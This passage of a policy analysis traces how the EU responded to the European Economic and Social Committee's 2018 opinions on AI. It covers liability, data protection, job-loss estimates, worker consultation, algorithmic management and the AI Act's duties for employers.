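The EU has done somewhat less on independent audits. For most listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, the provider checks its own system against the AI Act's requirements. National authorities can inspect the documentation afterwards and, under certain conditions, the source code. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, but a company that sells software for ranking job applicants faces no comparable audit.

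The Committee got most of what it wanted on product liability. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove one. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

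In 2022 the Commission had proposed a second directive, on AI liability, to help people who had to prove that somebody was at fault. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. This left a gap, because the new product liability rules cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not the harms in the Committee's own examples. A firm that loses a tender because of faulty software, or an applicant whom a biased program rejects, has to look for a remedy in other laws.

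Consumer law has changed piece by piece. Under a 2019 directive, for instance, online sellers that use automated decision-making to personalise a price must tell the customer. The Commission had proposed that directive in April 2018, before the Committee wrote its opinion.

The Committee's request on personal data has had the least success. The GDPR still allows companies to use such data without consent on several grounds, including their own legitimate interests, and the Commission's proposals of November 2025 would make it easier for them to develop AI on that ground. The Committee had asked the EU to keep the GDPR up to date with AI, but it surely hoped the updates would give users more control over their data.

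## What did it say about workers and civil society?

The Committee asked the Commission to study how AI would change jobs as well as how many it would eliminate, and wanted employers to inform and consult unions continuously. It also wanted associations and social enterprises to help shape AI, but said little about how they would do so. Most of its detailed thinking on work is in the Salis-Madinier opinion.

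### Lost jobs and changed jobs

In point 1.6.1 the EESC called for a thorough assessment of AI's effect on the labour market, in which the Commission would consider both workers whom machines might replace and jobs that would survive but change deeply. A bank clerk, for instance, may keep the job after software takes over the credit checks, but spend the day answering complaints about its decisions. In point 4.11 the Committee added that the study should cover not only production lines but also how firms might reorganise their work and rethink their business goals in dialogue with their staff.

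The Committee was especially concerned about people who were well into their careers but still far from retirement, many of whom viewed the changes with distrust and fear. Singling them out was sensible, because a 54-year-old may have too few working years left to benefit much from retraining but still be too far from a pension to wait for it. The Committee didn't propose anything specifically for this group, though.

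The European Commission had already promised some of what the Committee wanted. The Communication announced a report on AI and the labour market, and retraining schemes for occupations at risk of automation, with money from the European Social Fund. The Commission also planned to extend the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which helps workers after mass redundancies, to job losses due to automation. Until then the fund had mainly covered those due to globalisation or economic crisis.

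The Committee's main addition was its attention to what happens before workers lose their jobs. Retraining schemes and redundancy funds help people who are losing their work, but they don't give workers any influence over how their employer uses AI. The Committee also wanted training, and in its English key points it stressed the role of training programmes "in protecting European workers" (EESC). In point 1.7 it told the Commission to turn its promise to leave nobody behind into concrete action. But the opinion itself contains few concrete measures, and it includes no training budget or entitlement to time off for training.

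### Testing, monitoring and consultation

The Committee's advice for workplaces was more practical. Point 4.12 recommended that organisations in some situations test AI in several stages before using it fully. This would give staff time to train and feel safe with the technology, and would expose mistakes while they were still easy to correct. The Committee did not say which situations it meant or who should decide that a stage had succeeded.

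The Committee also wanted the ethics guidelines to include rules on transparency when employers use AI to hire people or to assess or monitor their work. Point 1.6 of the opinion also calls for a mandatory legal framework, but the Committee did not ask for these rules to be part of it. On a strict reading, it was asking for voluntary rules on one of the uses of AI that affect workers most.

In point 4.13 the Committee said that companies needed social dialogue, meaning discussion and negotiation between employers and workers' representatives, when they introduced new technology. It wanted unions and other workers' organisations to be informed and consulted continuously. A 2002 EU directive already required larger employers to inform and consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. The Committee's call for continuous consultation went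 further, since an employer can satisfy a duty to consult by holding a meeting shortly before installing the technology.

Some evidence now suggests that consulting workers need not slow companies down. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consultation preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. Three firms in a country with strong works councils can't show that the same would hold across Europe, but the result is evidence against the idea that employers must choose between productivity and job quality.

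### Why the estimates of lost jobs differed so much

The Salis-Madinier opinion gives a better reason for studying the labour market than the Guerini opinion. Its Polish edition, the EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2018), reports that researchers' estimates of the share of jobs at risk ranged from 9% to 54%, depending on the methods they chose.

The high estimates come from rating whole occupations. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked experts which occupations computers could take over, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to hundreds more occupations. Jeremy Bowles applied the ratings to European employment and arrived at 54%. Melanie Arntz and colleagues instead looked at the tasks individual workers do. Many bookkeepers, for example, also advise clients and work with colleagues, which may be harder to automate than keeping the books.

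The 9% figure counts only jobs in which machines could do more than 70% of the tasks. In an earlier opinion, the EESC attributed the figure to the OECD and added that another 25% of jobs would be transformed. By these estimates, nearly three times as many jobs would be changed as threatened, which supports the Guerini opinion's request to study both groups.

None of these figures was a forecast of unemployment. The Committee pointed out that adoption also depends on regulation, the economy, demography and public acceptance, and that the net effect depends on how many new jobs appear. The estimates predate generative AI, so they are out of date.

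The Committee complained in 2018 that the EU lacked adequate data on the digital economy and the use of AI, and the EU's data still need improvement. In April 2019 an expert group reported to the Commission on digital change and labour markets, but a single report cannot track a technology that keeps changing. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs*, found little immediate displacement in aggregate employment data. They called for a dedicated unit in the Commission's employment department, with live dashboards instead of infrequent reports. They also wanted AI companies to give researchers access to usage data, which no official survey can replace.

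### The machine that gives orders

The Committee thought the Commission's plans for education and training were not enough on their own. The Salis-Madinier opinion added several proposals, including that a worker must never merely carry out a machine's orders. According to the English key points, the EESC's *Artificial intelligence*, the Committee wanted the Commission's ethics guidelines to "draw a line in the sand for interaction between workers and intelligent machines".

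The Committee cited press reports of logistics centres where algorithms gave workers tasks with time limits and measured their performance as they worked. It feared a "digital Taylorism", a reference to the early twentieth-century management method that broke work into small, timed steps. Its remedies included ethics training for engineers and a clear definition of the tasks and responsibilities that stay with workers. Agence Europe's *EESC calls for safeguards on AI* (2018) shows that a Committee press release in October 2018 focused on the subordination of people to machines.

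The principle is attractive but hard to apply. A delivery driver who follows a navigation app is in one sense taking orders from a machine, but few people would object if the driver could choose another route. People start to object when software sets the task, the method and the deadline, and the worker can't depart from any of them. The Committee described the problem in similar terms in point 6.5. The experts' guidelines of April 2019 stated that AI should not subordinate people without justification and should aim at meaningful work. They did not define justification, so an employer could argue that efficiency was enough.

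The Committee wanted employers to make the criteria behind automated decisions understandable, though it did not ask them to publish the code of their algorithms, which would be of little use to most workers. It also wanted workers always to be able to turn to a human being. A rejected applicant could then ask what the program had looked for and have a person reconsider the result. The Guerini opinion did not ask for the same right for citizens dealing with public authorities.

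### A transition fund and an observatory

The Committee welcomed the wider scope of the Globalisation Adjustment Fund as a step towards a "fully-fledged European transition fund". Such a fund would also help companies and workers anticipate digital change and manage restructuring responsibly, whereas the existing one pays only after redundancies. The Committee repeated the idea in its 2019 opinion on the coordinated plan.

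The EU made only the smaller change. Since 2021 the fund has covered large-scale redundancies whatever their cause, including automation, and the usual threshold has fallen from 500 lost jobs to 200. The fund still helps people only after they have lost their work. A company that gradually stops replacing translators or call-centre staff who leave, without dismissing many at once, may never reach the threshold.

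The Committee also proposed a European observatory for AI ethics to monitor how the guidelines worked in practice, including inside companies. The EU never set one up. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office supervise compliance with the AI Act, but nobody has a general duty to check whether an employer follows the 2019 guidelines.

The Committee asked for a debate on how to pay for public services and social security if robots did more of the work, since labour taxes were Europe's main source of tax revenue. It did not recommend a robot tax or any other particular solution.

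### What associations and social enterprises were to do

In points 1.10 and 5.7 of the Guerini opinion, the Committee argued that civil society organisations and social enterprises could help the public understand and accept new technology, because their collaborative ways of working involve people directly in digital change. The Committee offered no evidence, but the argument is plausible. An association of blind people, for instance, could test a voice assistant with its members, explain its limits to them and tell the manufacturer what doesn't work.

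The word "accept" is awkward because it suggests that the main decisions have already been made and the public only needs to agree to them. The Committee was more ambitious in point 1.11, where it insisted that the technological revolution must not go ahead without the active involvement of workers, consumers and social organisations. In point 5.3 it wanted citizens to contribute to developing AI, where possible through "participatory governance", in which the people affected share in running a system.

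The opinion's only example of such governance was a brief suggestion that it could take a cooperative form, starting with the digital platforms that already organise work in new ways. The Committee probably had platform cooperatives in mind, which would fit Guerini's background. CoopCycle, a federation of bicycle-courier cooperatives that share a delivery app, is one example. Couriers who own the business can change how the app allocates orders, which couriers for conventional platforms usually cannot do.

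This model suits a small cooperative much better than a hospital or a tax office. The Committee did not explain how citizens would take part in governing a public system, who would choose them, which decisions they could make or who would pay for their time. It also did not say what should happen if they rejected the technology. These omissions are serious because the answers determine whether participation gives people any power.

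### The June 2018 summit

The stakeholder summit on AI that the Committee held with the Commission in Brussels on 18 June 2018 gives some idea of what it meant by involvement. People from business, universities, workers' organisations and NGOs met in three parallel groups, one for each aim of the strategy, according to the EESC's release, republished by Wired-Gov as *The EU cannot forget its values while developing artificial intelligence*.

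The participants wanted new forms of education to help people understand AI and adapt to a changing labour market. They also asked that all regions and member states benefit equally, and raised human rights and consumer protection. Mady Delvaux, who had led Parliament's work on robotics, asked who would have access to AI and thought sharing out the wealth would be "more complicated than the technology itself".

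The Committee was preparing both AI opinions at the time, so the discussion could inform them. The Guerini opinion shares the summit's interest in education and consumers, but these were already standard EESC subjects. Like the Committee itself, the summit brought together representatives of organisations. It was a fairly broad consultation, but it fell far short of the participatory governance in point 5.3.

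### Who joined the European AI Alliance?

In point 1.11, the Committee asked for the European AI Alliance to be a broad and representative platform that covered many occupations and included representatives of the workers who would have to communicate with intelligent machines. This was its most specific request on participation, but the Commission had already launched the Alliance in the week before the June summit, three months before the Committee adopted its opinion.

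The Alliance was mainly an online forum that anyone could join by registering. Members could discuss AI policy and comment on the work of the experts who wrote the ethics guidelines. The Commission also held large meetings, called assemblies. It says around 6,000 people and organisations have been involved.

That is broad participation, but not representation in the Committee's sense. Open registration attracts people who already follow AI policy and have time to write about it, and it doesn't reserve places for nurses, machine operators or shop assistants. Workers had a more direct voice in the expert group, which included an official of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The group's guidelines recommended that organisations inform and consult workers, and let them participate, throughout the introduction of AI. This recommendation was very close to the Committee's point 4.13,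 but employers didn't have to follow it.

### What the AI Act requires of employers

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers much of what the Committee worried about in 2018. It includes software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. It also includes systems that influence promotion and dismissal, allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and assess performance. The Act bans AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

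The Act requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system. This makes part of the transparency requested in point 1.6 compulsory but leaves out consultation. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, welcomed the duty to inform but regretted that lawmakers had relegated consultation to a recital, a passage in the preamble that creates no obligation by itself. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for Parliament, Pape (2026) notes that employers have fewer obligations under the Act than the companies that supply high-risk systems.

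The EU also narrowed the Act in May 2026 by removing machinery and its AI safety components from the high-risk rules that apply directly, according to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). The Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the separate law on machinery. Ståhl and Romani give the example of a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a worker and doesn't brake, leaving no record that would show why. Introducing such machines gradually, as the Committee recommended, might well reveal the fault, but it is no substitute for a legal duty on the manufacturer.

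### The Committee divides in 2025

In January 2025 Salis-Madinier returned to the subject with another own-initiative opinion, *Pro-worker AI*. The Committee now called for "enforced social dialogue" based on a new EU legal instrument. It wanted the EU to give all workers the protection against algorithmic management that platform workers already had. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign tasks, set shifts, rate performance or recommend discipline. The Committee also wanted employers to share their data protection assessments with workers' representatives.

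According to the EESC, the employers objected that the EU already had the tools it needed and that existing law would ensure a smooth introduction of AI. The plenary adopted the opinion by 142 votes to 103, with 14 abstentions, and rejected the employers' counter-opinion by 136 to 112, with 11 abstentions. In 2018, only one member had voted against Salis-Madinier's earlier text.

Gonçalo Lobo Xavier, the co-rapporteur of the Guerini opinion, was among the members who proposed the counter-opinion, according to the EESC's *Pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2025). He need not have changed his mind, because in its 2018 opinions the EESC endorsed consultation in general terms and relied largely on existing obligations, which employers could easily support. In 2025 it called for new obligations, after the EU had already passed the AI Act.

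### Towards a law on algorithmic management

Platform workers, such as couriers and drivers who find work through an app, were the first to get protection. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes the 2024 Platform Work Directive as introducing the EU's first duties on algorithmic transparency. Platforms must explain their automated systems, and a human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. In 2018, the Salis-Madinier opinion had criticised the fact that platform workers could not see the criteria that determined their pay and access to work. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

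The European Parliament wanted to go beyond platforms. In December 2025 it asked the Commission to propose a directive, in its resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). In March 2026 the Commission promised to respond with a legislative act, but also wanted EU action to encourage the use of AI at work, Agence Europe reported. The member states disagreed that month on whether new rules were necessary, according to a separate Agence Europe report. In an opinion the same month, the Committee (EESC, 2026) supported action and set out a roadmap for AI that would strengthen workers' rights and improve jobs.

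The Commission plans to address algorithmic management in a wider Quality Jobs Act. From July to September 2026 it consulted employers' organisations and unions a second time on the plan, which aims, among other things, to make automated decisions more transparent and reduce excessive monitoring, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). The ETUC wants legislation that keeps humans in control. Pape reports that BusinessEurope, the main employers' confederation, warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness and undermine social dialogue.

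Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "mid-caps" used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% used it to monitor performance. They point out that an employer can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets, and that the AI Act does not cover management software outside its definition of AI. They want collective bargaining over how these systems are introduced and designed, which would give unions more power than the consultation the Committee requested in 2018.

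At the end of November 2026, Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for the subject, hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal in early December. Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on a text before employers had any new obligations.
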